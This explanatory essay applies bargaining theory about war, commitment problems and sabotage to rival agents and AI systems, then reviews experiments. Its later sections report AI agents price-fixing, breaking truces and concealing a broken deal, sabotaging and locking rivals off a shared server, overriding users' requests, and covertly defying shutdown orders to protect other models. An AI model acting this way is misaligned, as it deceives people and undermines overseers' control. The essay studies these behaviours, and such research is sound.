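Drexler's argument is therefore most convincing for people and institutions that value each additional gain less than the last, and least convincing for the maximizers in Bostrom's examples, which do not. It also assumes that rivals can use their shares without undoing each other's work. The paperclip maximizer and minimizer could not do this, so each would still want the other's half, no matter how large its own half became.

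## Would opposed agents agree to limits, attack or trade?

Two agents that each want the other's share can both end up worse off by fighting, because a fight uses up resources that a settlement would save. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, treats this as the central puzzle about war. Both sides know in advance that fighting will bring losses, so they have reason to look for a division of the stakes that both would prefer to fighting. An explanation of war between rational states therefore has to show what kept them from finding such a division or from relying on it.

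### The bargaining range

Suppose states A and B dispute a territory worth 1 to each of them. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability p, and the war costs them c_A and c_B. A expects p − c_A from war and B expects 1 − p − c_B. If both are neutral to risk, they both prefer to war any settlement in which A's share of the territory lies between

p − c_A and p + c_B

In Fearon's example, two people have to divide $100 or fight for all of it. Fighting costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning. A fight is therefore worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30 to fighting. If they dislike risk, the range of acceptable splits is wider.

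The range of settlements that both agents prefer to war has width c_A + c_B, the sum of their costs of fighting, whatever the odds of winning. If A is stronger, it can demand more, but it still gains by settling. The result does not cover the paperclip maximizer and minimizer, which have no common interest in avoiding the damage of a war. One's cost is the negative of the other's, so the costs sum to zero and the range has no width.

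If both people in the example feel sure of winning, each values the fight at $80 and no split can satisfy them. Fearon argues that this mutual optimism needs explaining, because rational opponents could compare their evidence. They don't because each has reason to bluff in the hope of a better deal. In 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. But the Russians would have had no reason to believe Japan's boasts, and revealing its war plan would have made the plan less likely to work.

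Erik Gartzke replies in *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular dispute led to war is like explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. Fearon partly agrees. He concedes that states always have secrets and never have a world government to enforce their agreements, so neither fact alone can explain why bargaining fails in one case and succeeds in another.

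Some stakes also seem impossible to divide, such as the Spanish throne that France and Prussia quarrelled over before their war of 1870. Fearon doubts that this explains many wars, because states can add side payments or take turns. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that if one state would win a war with probability 0.6, both states would do better to hold a lottery that gives it the throne with probability 0.6, since they would face the same odds without the losses of fighting. But the loser might refuse to accept the result, so Powell counts indivisible stakes as one more case in which states cannot bind themselves to an agreement.

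### When one side is about to become stronger

Powell accepts that private information matters but thinks it explains some wars poorly. After a few years of civil war, both sides usually know each other's strength well, yet many such wars continue. In 1939, Britain moved towards war as it became more certain of Hitler's aims. Powell instead explains such wars by large, rapid shifts in power between sides that cannot make binding promises.

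Suppose A and B share a flow of 1 unit per period for 11 periods. Either can start a war, in which each loses 0.1 units once and the winner takes all of the remaining flow. They are evenly matched now, but A is growing, so B's chance of winning will be only 0.2 from the second period onwards.

If B attacks now, it expects 0.5 × 11 − 0.1 = 5.4. If it waits, A can give it at most the whole flow in the first period, worth 1. After that, B could get only 0.2 × 10 − 0.1 = 1.9 by fighting, so A has no reason to give it more. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + 1.9 = 2.9 to B, so B attacks.

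| Outcome | A's total | B's total |
|---|---|---|
| War in the first period | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Peace while A grows, with B taking the whole first period | 8.1 | 2.9 |
| A verified freeze on A's growth, with equal shares | 5.5 | 5.5 |

A might promise to go on sharing equally after it has grown. Keeping that promise would bring A 5 units over the last ten periods, while breaking it would bring 8.1, because B would accept 1.9 rather than fight. B can work this out in the first period, so the promise does not change its decision. Even if B could dictate the later terms, A would fight rather than accept less than 0.8 × 10 − 0.1 = 7.9. B's total would then be 1 + 2.1 = 3.1, below 5.4.

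Powell gives a general condition for this kind of breakdown. Bargaining fails when the shift in power within one period is larger than the bargaining surplus, which is the whole flow minus what both sides could get by fighting. In the example, what A can secure by fighting rises by 2.5, from 5.4 in the first period to 7.9 in the second, while the surplus is only 11 − 5.4 − 5.4 = 0.2.

The speed of the shift matters as much as its size. If B's chance of winning still fell to 0.2, but by only 0.03 each period, there would be no war. B could get 0.47 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.6 by fighting in the second period, so A could keep the peace by giving B 0.8 of the first period's flow and similar shares later.

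With the sudden shift, a freeze makes both sides better off than war. A gains by limiting its own capability, because the growth it gives up would have provoked an attack. Fearon notes that a rising state can have this incentive, citing European powers that gained territory and then allowed their rivals compensating gains. A need not stop growing altogether, because B would accept a fall in its chances from 0.5 to 0.45 in return for all of the first period's flow, and A would then get 5.6. But halving both sides' strength would not help if the odds depend only on the ratio of their strengths, since B's chances would still fall to 0.2.

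Fearon stresses that the declining side fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it does not fear an attack. In 1914, German leaders worried that a more powerful Russia would push harder in the Balkans and destabilize Austria-Hungary. Russia could have promised restraint, but nobody could have enforced the promise. The example is imperfect, because German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would give way. Fearon concludes only that the fear of decline made them more willing to risk war.

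Powell adds that agents may fight even without a shift in power, because deterring an enemy forever may cost more than trying to eliminate it. Suppose A and B stay evenly matched, but each must spend 0.1 per period on arms to deter the other. Peace is then worth 5.5 − 1.1 = 4.4 to each, while a war that ended the need for arms would be worth 5.4. A limit on arms would prevent this war only if it cut each side's spending to about 0.009 per period.

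### The security dilemma and verification

Some preparations for defence also make other agents less safe. A lock on the paperclip maker's switch threatens nobody, but a guard robot that can leave the building could also raid the staple maker. The staple maker may then buy its own guard, even if neither maker intends any harm. Political scientists call this the security dilemma, a term that Fearon traces to John Herz (1950) and Robert Jervis (1978). It can produce an arms race between agents that would both prefer to stay unarmed.

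Fearon does not think the security dilemma explains war by itself, since two frightened states could still gain by settling. The danger is greater when striking first gives an advantage. Suppose war costs each side 0.1 and whoever attacks first wins with probability 0.65. Each side then needs a share of at least 0.65 − 0.1 = 0.55 to have no reason to attack, but the two shares would add up to more than 1, so no division satisfies both. Fearon compares the two sides to gunslingers who would rather live in peace but fear being shot in the back. The prospect of future cooperation does not help them, because a dead gunslinger cannot retaliate. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often rule out peace, and thinks they more likely make other disputes harder to settle by leaving fewer agreements under which neither side would gain by attacking.

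Inspectors can make a freeze credible, but they have to be very reliable. In the 11-period example, A gets 5.5 if it honours the freeze. If it grows in secret and nobody notices, it gets 0.5 in the first period and 8.1 afterwards, a total of 8.6. If B catches it in the first period and attacks at even odds, A gets 5.4. Cheating therefore pays unless the probability of detection, d, satisfies

(1 − d) × 8.6 + d × 5.4 ≤ 5.5

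which requires d to be at least 0.97. The figure is so high because a cheat that B catches loses only 0.1 compared with keeping the agreement. If war cost each side 1 instead of 0.1, a detection rate of 80 per cent would be enough.

Inspectors also have to discover the growth before the second period, because by then B's chances have already fallen. They have to avoid false alarms, which could start the war that the freeze was meant to prevent. A workable scheme also has to verify that a rival is not growing while hiding how best to attack it. A state that opens its bases to inspectors may reveal where it is weak, much as Japan would have done by explaining its plans in 1904.

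### Moral trade

People with opposed values can sometimes do better than a truce. *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) describes two colleagues who each plan to donate $1,000, Rebecca to a campaign for gun rights and Christopher to one for gun control. Their donations would largely cancel out. Both also approve of the charity Oxfam, so they agree to give it the $2,000 instead. Each would rather be the only one funding a gun campaign, but both prefer the deal to funding opposing campaigns.

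This deal does more than cap contest spending, because the money goes to something both sides value. It can work even if one side planned to give more than the other. If Christopher had planned to give $10,000, he could redirect $1,000 and still give $9,000 to his campaign. The two sides also don't have to agree about whose campaign is more effective. Suppose each thinks a dollar given to their own side does twice as much as a dollar given to the other. Each then sees the two original $1,000 donations as worth a net $500 to their own cause. They should accept the deal if they think a dollar to Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to their own campaign.

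Moral trade requires agents to have some values in common. The paperclip maximizer and minimizer could agree to use their wire for staples if both also valued staples, but no third use of the wire could satisfy them both if they cared only about paperclips.

Ord thinks trust is the main practical obstacle. A receipt can show Rebecca that Christopher gave the money to Oxfam, but she has to trust that he would otherwise have given it to the gun control campaign. The possibility of a deal may also encourage people to do things that others dislike. For example, someone who doesn't care about animals might start eating meat in the hope that a vegetarian will pay them to stop. Ord expects that people would stop offering such deals if the deals made matters worse overall.

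Few people have tried moral trade on a large scale. During the American presidential elections of 2000 and 2004, websites helped voters in different states exchange votes. In 2012, Repledge.com planned to collect donations meant for the two main parties and send the amounts that cancelled out to charity. It closed before any trades took place, apparently because of uncertainty about election law. So it remains unclear how many committed opponents would accept such a deal.

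### Merging two goals into one

Two agents could also stop competing by handing their resources to a machine that maximizes a weighted sum of their utilities:

merged utility = w × u₁ + (1 − w) × u₂

The machine would waste nothing on internal fighting, but this does not help every pair of agents. If the paperclip maximizer's utility is n and the minimizer's is −n, their weighted sum is (2w − 1)n. The machine makes as many paperclips as it can if w is above ½, makes as few as it can if w is below ½, and is indifferent to the number if w is ½. The two agents would therefore still have to fight over w as hard as they fought over the wire.

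Merging works better for the two risk-averse machines whose utilities were 1 − exp(−x) and 1 − exp(x), where x is the change in the stock of paperclips in millions. Their merged utility is highest at

x = ½ ln(w/(1 − w))

With equal weights, the merged machine leaves the stock alone. Suppose instead that the maximizer would win a fight nine times in ten, and that the winner could change the stock by 2 million paperclips. If the two merge with w = 0.9, the machine adds about 1.1 million. Merging raises the maximizer's expected utility from 0.14 to 0.67 and the minimizer's from −5.66 to −2.

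The weight can differ from the odds of victory. If the winner of a fight could change the stock by only 1 million, a merged machine with w = 0.9 would add the full million, and the minimizer would do better by fighting. With w = 0.8, the machine would add about 0.7 million, and both agents would do better by merging. So they still have to bargain over the weight, but they have more to gain from agreeing than they did with strictly opposite utilities.

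Each agent also has to be sure that the machine will pursue the merged goal and that the other agent has not held back resources. Humans would find that hard to check. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) suggests that advanced AIs might be able to make credible commitments that humans cannot. If so, merging would be easier for them. But they might also make more credible threats, which would not necessarily lead to peace.

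### Can values keep their share without a fight?

B attacked in the 11-period example because it expected its share to shrink. An agent that expected to keep its share would have less reason to attack. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano (2019) asks when human values could keep their share of influence. Suppose AIs with goals unlike ours control 1 per cent of the world's resources, and humans control the rest in 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AIs. If every group can copy whatever the AIs do to gain influence, each should end up with as much influence as the AIs, and humans should keep 99 per cent of the total.

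"Stealing" a strategy means copying it, as when two investors with different aims buy the same shares. The strategy-stealing assumption is that any strategy an AI could use to influence the distant future has a counterpart that a group of humans with equal resources could use. Christiano does not think this is strictly true, but he considers it a good enough approximation to start from and lists eleven ways it could fail.

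The most important obstacle to copying a rival's strategy is that people may not be able to build AIs that share their goals. Another is that the two sides may spend different shares of their resources on the distant future. If AIs with 1 per cent of all resources devote everything to it while humans devote only a tenth of theirs, and influence is proportional to spending, the AIs end up with about 9 per cent of the influence. A third obstacle is that a small group that did not mind destroying the world could threaten to do so unless it was given half, and the majority could not copy the threat because it would not want to carry it out. But a majority can also stop a minority by force instead of copying it.

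In a 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a problem harder than an ordinary arms race, in which all sides would prefer to spend less and would gain from an agreement. It involves "locusts", agents that want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. A paperclip maximizer that reaches a new galaxy wants to save most of it for paperclips, while a locust would burn the whole galaxy to reach the next one 1 per cent sooner. Agents with other goals cannot copy the locust without destroying the resources they came for. They also cannot offer it a mutual slowdown, because it wants to burn resources.

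This is probably too pessimistic about bargaining. A locust that expected a coalition to destroy it would rather consume a small territory than nothing, so it might accept a limit that others could enforce. Carlsmith is right that the locust would not share the coalition's regret about waste, which removes the usual reason for settling. Fearon's argument likewise does not apply to states that enjoy fighting for its own sake.

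How much locusts would matter depends partly on whether a small force could defend a galaxy against a large one. One commenter on the talk put the chance that defence has the advantage in space at about 80 per cent, and estimated that ignoring locusts would lose about a fifth of the future's value. Carlsmith is less confident about defence and thinks the best futures would require people to prevent locusts from arising or growing. Agents that fear a locust therefore have some reason to weaken it early. But Carlsmith also warns that a power strong enough to prevent locusts could become a tyranny or halt progress, which gives other agents some reason to fear it.

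### War and trade between humans and AI

*Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (Goldstein, 2025) applies the bargaining model to AI systems that have goals in conflict with ours, can plan strategically and are roughly as powerful as humans. Goldstein expects the usual obstacles to peace to be larger in this case. AI capabilities are hard to measure, and the two sides may draw different conclusions from the same evidence. AI capabilities may also rise suddenly, as those of B's rival did in the 11-period example.

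Goldstein's third obstacle is a shortage of focal points, limits so obvious that each side expects the other to respect them. Human enemies can agree to spare each other's cities or to stop at a river. AIs may have no cities, civilians or territory, so humans and AIs may have no equivalent limits to observe. Goldstein suggests giving AIs some territory, designing them to analyse information as humans do, and perhaps letting them take part in democratic politics.

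Goldstein also proposes capping improvements in AI capabilities, which corresponds to the freeze. In the example, however, A controls its own growth and can offer to stop. AI systems become more capable largely because companies train them, so an AI that wanted a cap could not bring one about alone, and competing companies might each refuse to be the first to accept one.

The model is also less useful when one side is far stronger. Goldstein compares this to people stepping on an anthill. In Fearon's formula, if A is certain to win, it will accept any share above 1 − c_A, where c_A is what A would lose by fighting. B can therefore keep at most c_A. If c_A is close to zero, the two sides can still settle, but B gets almost nothing.

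In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) look for a legal way to make peace more attractive. They argue that under current law, humans and capable AIs would face a prisoner's dilemma. An AI company would want to replace a system that shares 40 per cent of its goals with one that shares 80 per cent, which would give the first system reason to resist. Threatening to punish that system would do little to deter it, since it already expects to be shut down.

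Salib and Goldstein argue that AIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. An AI might, for example, supply a cure for a cancer in return for computing power. Many small deals like this could make a peaceful future too valuable to give up, even though no court could enforce a contract in which each side promised not to destroy the other, because there might be nobody left to sue. A right not to be shut down would not solve the problem either, they argue, because humans could not credibly promise to respect it as AIs grew stronger, and it would take from humans roughly what it gave to AIs.

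A simple game shows how trade might make peace worthwhile. Suppose each side gets 5 if both keep the peace and 2 if both attack. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 10 and its victim 0. Attacking is better whatever the other side does. Now suppose that trade adds 6 to each side's payoff from mutual peace, raising it to 11. Keeping the peace is now the best reply to a peaceful opponent, but attacking is still the best reply to an attack. Each side should therefore keep the peace only if it thinks the probability that the other will do so is above 2/3. If trade added 15 instead, a probability above 1/6 would be enough.

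The proposal is plausible if each side has something the other wants and cannot easily take. Salib and Goldstein argue that human labour may remain useful even when AIs are better at everything, for the same reason that the paperclip maker gained by trading with a slower staple maker. But that gain protected the staple maker only if conquest would have reduced the paperclip maker's output enough to make trade the better option. Property rights could also let AIs accumulate resources faster than humans, shifting power in a way that makes a preventive attack attractive. The law would then have to slow that shift as well as encourage trade.

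### States that sabotage each other's AI projects

States face a similar problem. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's account to countries racing to build superintelligence, and argues that hidden information, and especially the difficulty of making commitments, create a significant risk of war before any country succeeds. If the first state to succeed could dominate the rest, its rivals would face a larger and more sudden fall in power than B did.

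Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states could deter one another from seeking decisive superiority through AI. Each state would expect its rivals to sabotage any such attempt, first by covert cyberattacks and, if those failed, perhaps by strikes on data centres, and so would not make one. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction.

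Sabotage can be a cheaper substitute for war, but only if it is reliable or its failure quickly becomes obvious. Suppose that B, in the 11-period example, can try to stop A's growth at a cost of 0.05:

| B's choice | B's expected total |
|---|---|
| War in the first period | 5.40 |
| Sabotage that always works | 5.45 |
| Sabotage that fails one time in ten, with B finding out too late | 5.14 |
| Sabotage that fails one time in ten, with B finding out in time to fight at even odds | 5.44 |

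B would therefore rather go to war than rely on sabotage that might fail without its knowledge. If war were much more destructive, costing each side 1, B would prefer the sabotage, because it would expect 5.05 from that and only 4.5 from fighting.

The required knowledge about AI is hard to get. A state may not be able to tell a rival's ordinary training run from a decisive one, and better algorithms can raise capability without any new building for a satellite to see. A state could also spread its work over several sites or hide copies of its models, so sabotage would only delay it. If the attacked state could not tell a cyberattack from the start of a wider war, it might retaliate against more than the attacker's computers. Nuclear deterrence avoids some of these problems because a nuclear attack is hard to miss, whereas a state might cross the threshold for sabotage without either side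 being sure that it had.

The threat of sabotage might still help states agree to inspections. A state that expects its rivals to wreck its project would lose less by accepting a verified limit, and the rivals would no longer have to guess when to strike. But inspectors, like saboteurs, would have to detect a dangerous advance before it changed the balance of power.

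## How do AI systems treat rivals in experiments?

An AI system in an experiment may harm a rival because it has worked out that the harm serves its goal. It may also do so because the researchers rewarded the harm directly or because the prompt suggested it. A language model may be imitating people and fictional characters in its training text. Researchers can separate these explanations by changing only how useful the harm is. A system that harms its rival only as a means to its goal should stop when the harm no longer helps.

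### Agents that gather apples

In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017), two agents move around a grid and get a reward of 1 for each apple they pick. Each can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the other agent from the game for a while. Neither gets any reward for a hit, so an agent's only reason to fire is to have the apples to itself. The agents learned by trial and error over 40 million steps.

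The researchers varied how quickly apples grew back and how long a hit removed an agent from play. They measured aggression by how often an agent fired while both agents were in play. Agents fired more when apples were scarcer or when a hit removed the rival for longer.

In the version of the game that *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) uses to test strategies written by language models, a rival hit twice stays away for 25 steps. Suppose an agent can pick at most one apple every 10 steps, shares the supply equally while its rival is present, and needs 10 steps to hit the rival twice.

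| New apples | Length of removal | Apples gained by removal | Apples lost while aiming | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 every 10 steps | 25 steps | 1.25 | 0.5 | +0.75 |
| 1 every 10 steps | 5 steps | 0.25 | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| 2 every 10 steps | 25 steps | 0 | 1 | −1 |

In the last row, each agent already picks apples as fast as it can, so it gains nothing by being alone.

Patient agents fired more than impatient ones, probably because an agent gets the extra apples only after its rival has gone. Similarly, in the grid experiments with POWER, only an AI that planned far ahead found an advantage in trapping the human agent. But when apples grew back faster than one agent could pick them, even patient agents did not learn to attack.

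Agents with larger neural networks were also more aggressive. Leibo and colleagues explain that hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples. In their second game, Wolfpack, two hunters earn more by catching their prey together. Cooperating is the harder skill in that game, and larger networks made the agents more cooperative. Greater ability therefore seems to have helped the agents learn the harder strategy in each game, whether it was hostile or cooperative.

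The researchers then matched aggressive agents with peaceful ones to see what each earned. Most of the cases where individual and common interests conflicted were prisoner's dilemmas. An agent had reason to attack a peaceful rival for its apples. It also had reason to attack an aggressive rival, because two aggressive agents took turns removing each other, so each had some time alone with the apples, whereas a peaceful agent with an aggressive rival had none.

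This experiment is good evidence that agents can learn to harm a rival purely as a means, because they had no human text to imitate and their aggression changed with how useful it was. However, the experiment gave them a weapon, and they treated each other as part of the environment instead of reasoning about what the other wanted. The experiment also varied how much the agents competed but not their goals, since both always wanted apples for themselves.

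### Hiders that lock away the ramps

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) gave two teams directly opposed rewards. One to three hiders played against one to three seekers in a simulated space with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. At each step, the hiders got 1 if all of them were hidden and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers got the reverse. The seekers could not move for the first 40 per cent of each game, which gave the hiders time to prepare. Either side could lock an object in place, and only that side could unlock it.

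After about 25 million games, the hiders learned to build shelters from boxes. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to climb in with a ramp. About 10 million games later, the hiders began dragging the ramps to the edge of the play area and locking them there before building their shelter.

Baker and colleagues expected the contest to end there. But after a total of 380 million games, the seekers had learned to climb a locked ramp onto a loose box and ride the box to the shelter, which the simulated physics happened to allow. The hiders responded by locking the boxes too, but their rewards kept falling, probably because teams of one or two hiders often didn't have time to lock every box.

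No agent was rewarded for touching a ramp, so the hiders learned on their own to protect their position by keeping the ramps from the seekers. They gave up little, since they had no use for the ramps. But the rewards made the game zero-sum, apart from a penalty for leaving the play area. The experiment shows how opposed agents can come to limit a rival's capability, but it doesn't show whether agents with other goals would do the same.

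### Language models that run out of energy

Language models learn habits from human text and later training, which makes their behaviour harder to interpret. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put eight models, now well behind the best, in a simulated world where agents use energy whether they move or wait, and die if they run out. The prompt set no goal but listed the available actions, including to "attack and kill other agents in your local view to get their energy".

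In the harshest test, two copies of a model started side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere.

| Model | Attacked, ordinary prompt | Attacked, prompt calls it a game | Shared energy, ordinary prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 17% |
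| GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4o mini | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The comparison condition added one sentence, which told the model that it was a player in a simulation game. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that GPT-4o attacked less under this prompt because its ordinary behaviour reflected a real survival instinct. A simpler reading is that the model was sensitive to wording, since the added sentence did not change what it would gain by attacking. The samples are also very small. Every percentage is a multiple of one-sixth, which suggests six trials for each condition. If so, a gap as large as GPT-4o's would occur by chance about 8 per cent of the time even if the added sentence had no effect.

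Masumori and Ikegami also tried "attack and eliminate" and "attack" in place of "attack and kill", with similar results. The behavior therefore did not depend on the word "kill", but they still told the model in every version that it could take energy by attacking. They conclude that larger models are more aggressive, but GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked in the two-agent test.

Another of their tests suggests that these models did not value survival simply as a means. They told agents to fetch treasure, which in some trials lay beyond a zone of lethal poison. GPT-4o always obeyed when the path was safe but only a third of the time when it was not. An agent that valued survival only as a way to get the treasure would have had no reason to save itself by giving up the treasure. But GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro went ahead every time.

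### Rival vending machines

In Vending-Bench Arena, a test by the AI security company Andon Labs, several language models each run a simulated vending machine at the same location and try to end up with as much money as possible. Futurism reports that this set-up leads to price wars. The agents compete for the same customers, but their goals are not fully opposed, because higher prices can benefit all the sellers.

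According to Claude World, Claude Opus 4.6 persuaded Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3 for water. Like a cap on contest spending, a price floor can benefit all the competitors, although each would gain by breaking it.

In a later round, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that no one sell drinks for less than $2.15. Reece (2026), quoting TechCrunch, reports that when its competitors agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14. All three machines paid $1.50 per drink. If they had split the customers equally at $2.15, each would have made an average of about 22 cents per customer ($0.65 ÷ 3). At $2.14, Sol would make 64 cents per customer if every customer chose the cheapest machine.

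TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all runs, GPT-5.6 Sol two and Kimi K3 one. According to TechFeed, Opus 5 also abandoned a deal with Kimi K3 and did not tell it for a week, while both competitors undercut it.

Undercutting hurts rivals only as a by-product of winning customers, but some of the models' other tactics targeted rivals' ability to do business. AI in Arabia's *AI vending machines form cartel over profit orders* describes Claude steering competitors towards expensive suppliers, which raises their costs. Claude Fable 5 planned to make a competitor dependent on it for stock so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* quotes the model's reasoning about an arrangement "where I control the supply chain". The plan would have kept the competitor in business,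 much as a paperclip maker might prefer a dependent staple maker to a ruined one.

Models with the same goal of making money behaved differently. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 formed fewer cartels than earlier models and showed none of their deceptive or power-seeking conduct, but also earned less. Fable 5 then returned to the older tactics. Against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, it was the only model to start price-fixing, and it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of Andon Labs' other simulations. The shared goal can't explain these differences, which probably come from how developers trained the models.

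The arena doesn't include a condition where the sellers share their profits, so nobody can say how much of the bad behaviour depends on rivalry. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game with a narrower comparison, between agents that had a private channel and agents that had no direct channel. In the game, three to eight agents sold the same goods, each trying to maximize its own profit. Agents with a private channel had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. The collusion didn't depend on being able to talk, because agents without a direct channel still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public list.

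### Three agents and one server

Anthropic also tested agents with incompatible instructions. The researchers asked three copies of a model to rewrite the same program on a shared server, each in a different programming language. At first, the copies had no information about one another. The researchers ran 120 episodes of up to four hours with each model.

The agents soon concluded that someone was deliberately obstructing them. They began to stop each other's programs and disguise their own, and in many cases they locked the others out of the server. The task did not call for any of this, but it gave the agents control over a shared machine and only one of them could succeed, so locking out the others was an effective way to finish the job.

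Most episodes with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 ended with one agent winning by force or with no settlement. With Claude Mythos 5, 98 per cent of episodes ended in a truce, although in some, one agent locked the others out before letting them back in. Agents that made peace often apologized, removed their sabotage and asked a human to decide.

In several episodes, the Mythos 5 agents agreed to compare the speed of their programs and let the winner keep the server. This resembles Powell's lottery for a throne that two states can't divide. The comparison was not entirely fair, since one agent looked for measures that seemed neutral but would favour its own language. The losers still accepted the result, even though this meant abandoning their instructions.

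Anthropic reports no matched episodes in which the three agents had the same target language. In another of its experiments, up to 80 agents built a computer game together but coordinated poorly, often leaving one another's contributions unmerged or avoiding work on the same files. That experiment can't serve as a control because building a game differs from rewriting a program in too many ways. The sabotage in the server experiment may have come from the incompatible instructions, or partly from a more general tendency to treat unexplained interference as an attack.

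### One agent for each user

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studies the milder conflicts that arise when people send separate agents to use the same resource. In one of its settings, between 4 and 16 researchers each have an agent run a set of computing jobs overnight. The jobs share a budget too small for all of them. In one scenario, they need 288 million units of AI output and the budget allows 100 million. The agents can message one another and use a tool to stop or shrink anyone's jobs.

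The models differed in how often their agents used it on one another's jobs without consent. Claude Opus 5 agents never did, and Claude Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times per episode on average. Agents running the two GPT-5.6 models and Qwen3.8-max averaged between 3.9 and 7.1 times per episode. Another language model judged whether the owner had consented, and the researchers did not check its judgments against human judgments.

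These agents may have been pursuing their own users' interests, the group's, or both. Episodes with such interference usually achieved more of the total possible value than episodes of the same scenario without it. When the budget can't cover every job, stopping an unimportant one leaves more for an important one.

The main comparison was with a single agent that served everyone.

| Percentage of the best possible result | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
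|---|---|---|
| One agent for all users | 64 | 32 |
| One agent per user, able to communicate | 30 | 12 |
| One agent per user, unable to communicate | 7 | 2 |

Separate agents did much worse, but mostly not because they fought. In larger teams, many agents never acted. For Sonnet 5, the share of agents that did anything fell from 66 per cent in teams of four to 10 per cent in teams of sixteen. Adding a team leader told to get as much valuable work done as possible improved the results at every team size.

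In another setting, agents placed a shared food order or booked a trip together. At least one agent overrode another user's explicit request in 65 to 77 per cent of episodes, depending on the model. Missed messages, rather than hostility, seem to explain many of these overrides. Another agent had nearly always sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had seen it only 47 to 67 per cent of the time. Paliskara and colleagues reran the failed episodes. For Opus 5, agents respected the request in 45.5 per cent of them when nothing was changed, and in 73.1 per cent when the software stopped agents from ordering before they had read their messages.

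Some agents yielded too readily to their rivals. In a simulated clinic with a full calendar, an agent could get an urgent patient seen in time only by moving a routine appointment. Opus 5 agents often booked a later day instead, although the patient could not safely wait. After the researchers told every agent to insist on a same-day visit, use information from other callers and book before ending the call, the success rate rose from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent.

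The comparison with a single agent changes the number of agents, what each agent knows and whose interests it serves all at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of conflicting goals. Separate agents with a common goal would be a better control.

### Models that protect other models

Some language models help another AI system without being asked. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1, on tasks that would lead to another model's shutdown. Toback (2026) describes an example in *I'm Sorry Hal, I Can't Say That*, in which a fictional company asks Gemini 3 Pro to decommission a server. All eight sometimes violated their instructions in order to protect the other model, at rates of up to 99 per cent.

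The prompt told the models only about their past dealings with the other system. Berkeley computer scientist Dawn Song stressed in Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) that the prompt did not mention protecting anyone. The comparison condition changed how cooperative the other system had been. Models protected cooperative systems more, but they also protected some systems they recognized as uncooperative.

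These results count against the idea that language models treat every other AI as a rival to weaken. They don't show that models would protect a competitor, because the two systems had nothing to compete for. They also don't fit instrumental convergence particularly well. An agent has reason to preserve others that share its goals, but protecting the other model didn't help with the task, and a partner that had been uncooperative was unlikely to become an ally.

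The models may have been imitating human loyalty, or applying a general rule against harm more widely than their developers intended. *Peer preservation in LLMs*, a replication, gives some support to the second explanation. It counts open refusals separately from covert protection and reports that Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 in particular sometimes refused because they considered the shutdown unethical.

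### A benchmark for instrumental convergence

InstrumentalEval, a benchmark from 2025, is meant to measure instrumental convergence in general, which none of the studies above set out to do. It has 76 written tasks in six categories, such as avoiding shutdown, self-copying and deceiving people. A second language model scores each answer from 0 to 1 for signs of the behaviour. The overall result is the percentage of answers that score at least 0.5.

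Few of the tasks concern rivals. In one that comes close, an AI is organizing a climate conference that some influential sceptics plan to attend, and it has to explain how it would handle them. The prompt includes questions about indirect approaches and steps that people might not notice straight away, so it partly suggests the answer the benchmark is meant to detect.

Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, used the benchmark to test whether reinforcement learning makes such answers more common. They chose OLMo-3-7B-Think because its developers had released copies of the model from many points in its training. The model first learned to imitate good answers, then to prefer better answers to worse ones, and finally to solve problems that a program can check, such as mathematics and coding problems. This last stage is called reinforcement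 learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

| Stage of training | Tasks with convergent answers, out of 76 | Percentage |
|---|---|---|
| After imitation | 19 | 25.0 |
| After learning preferences | 29 | 38.2 |
| RLVR, step 200 | 35 | 46.1 |
| RLVR, step 800 | 17 | 22.4 |
| After RLVR | 9 | 11.8 |

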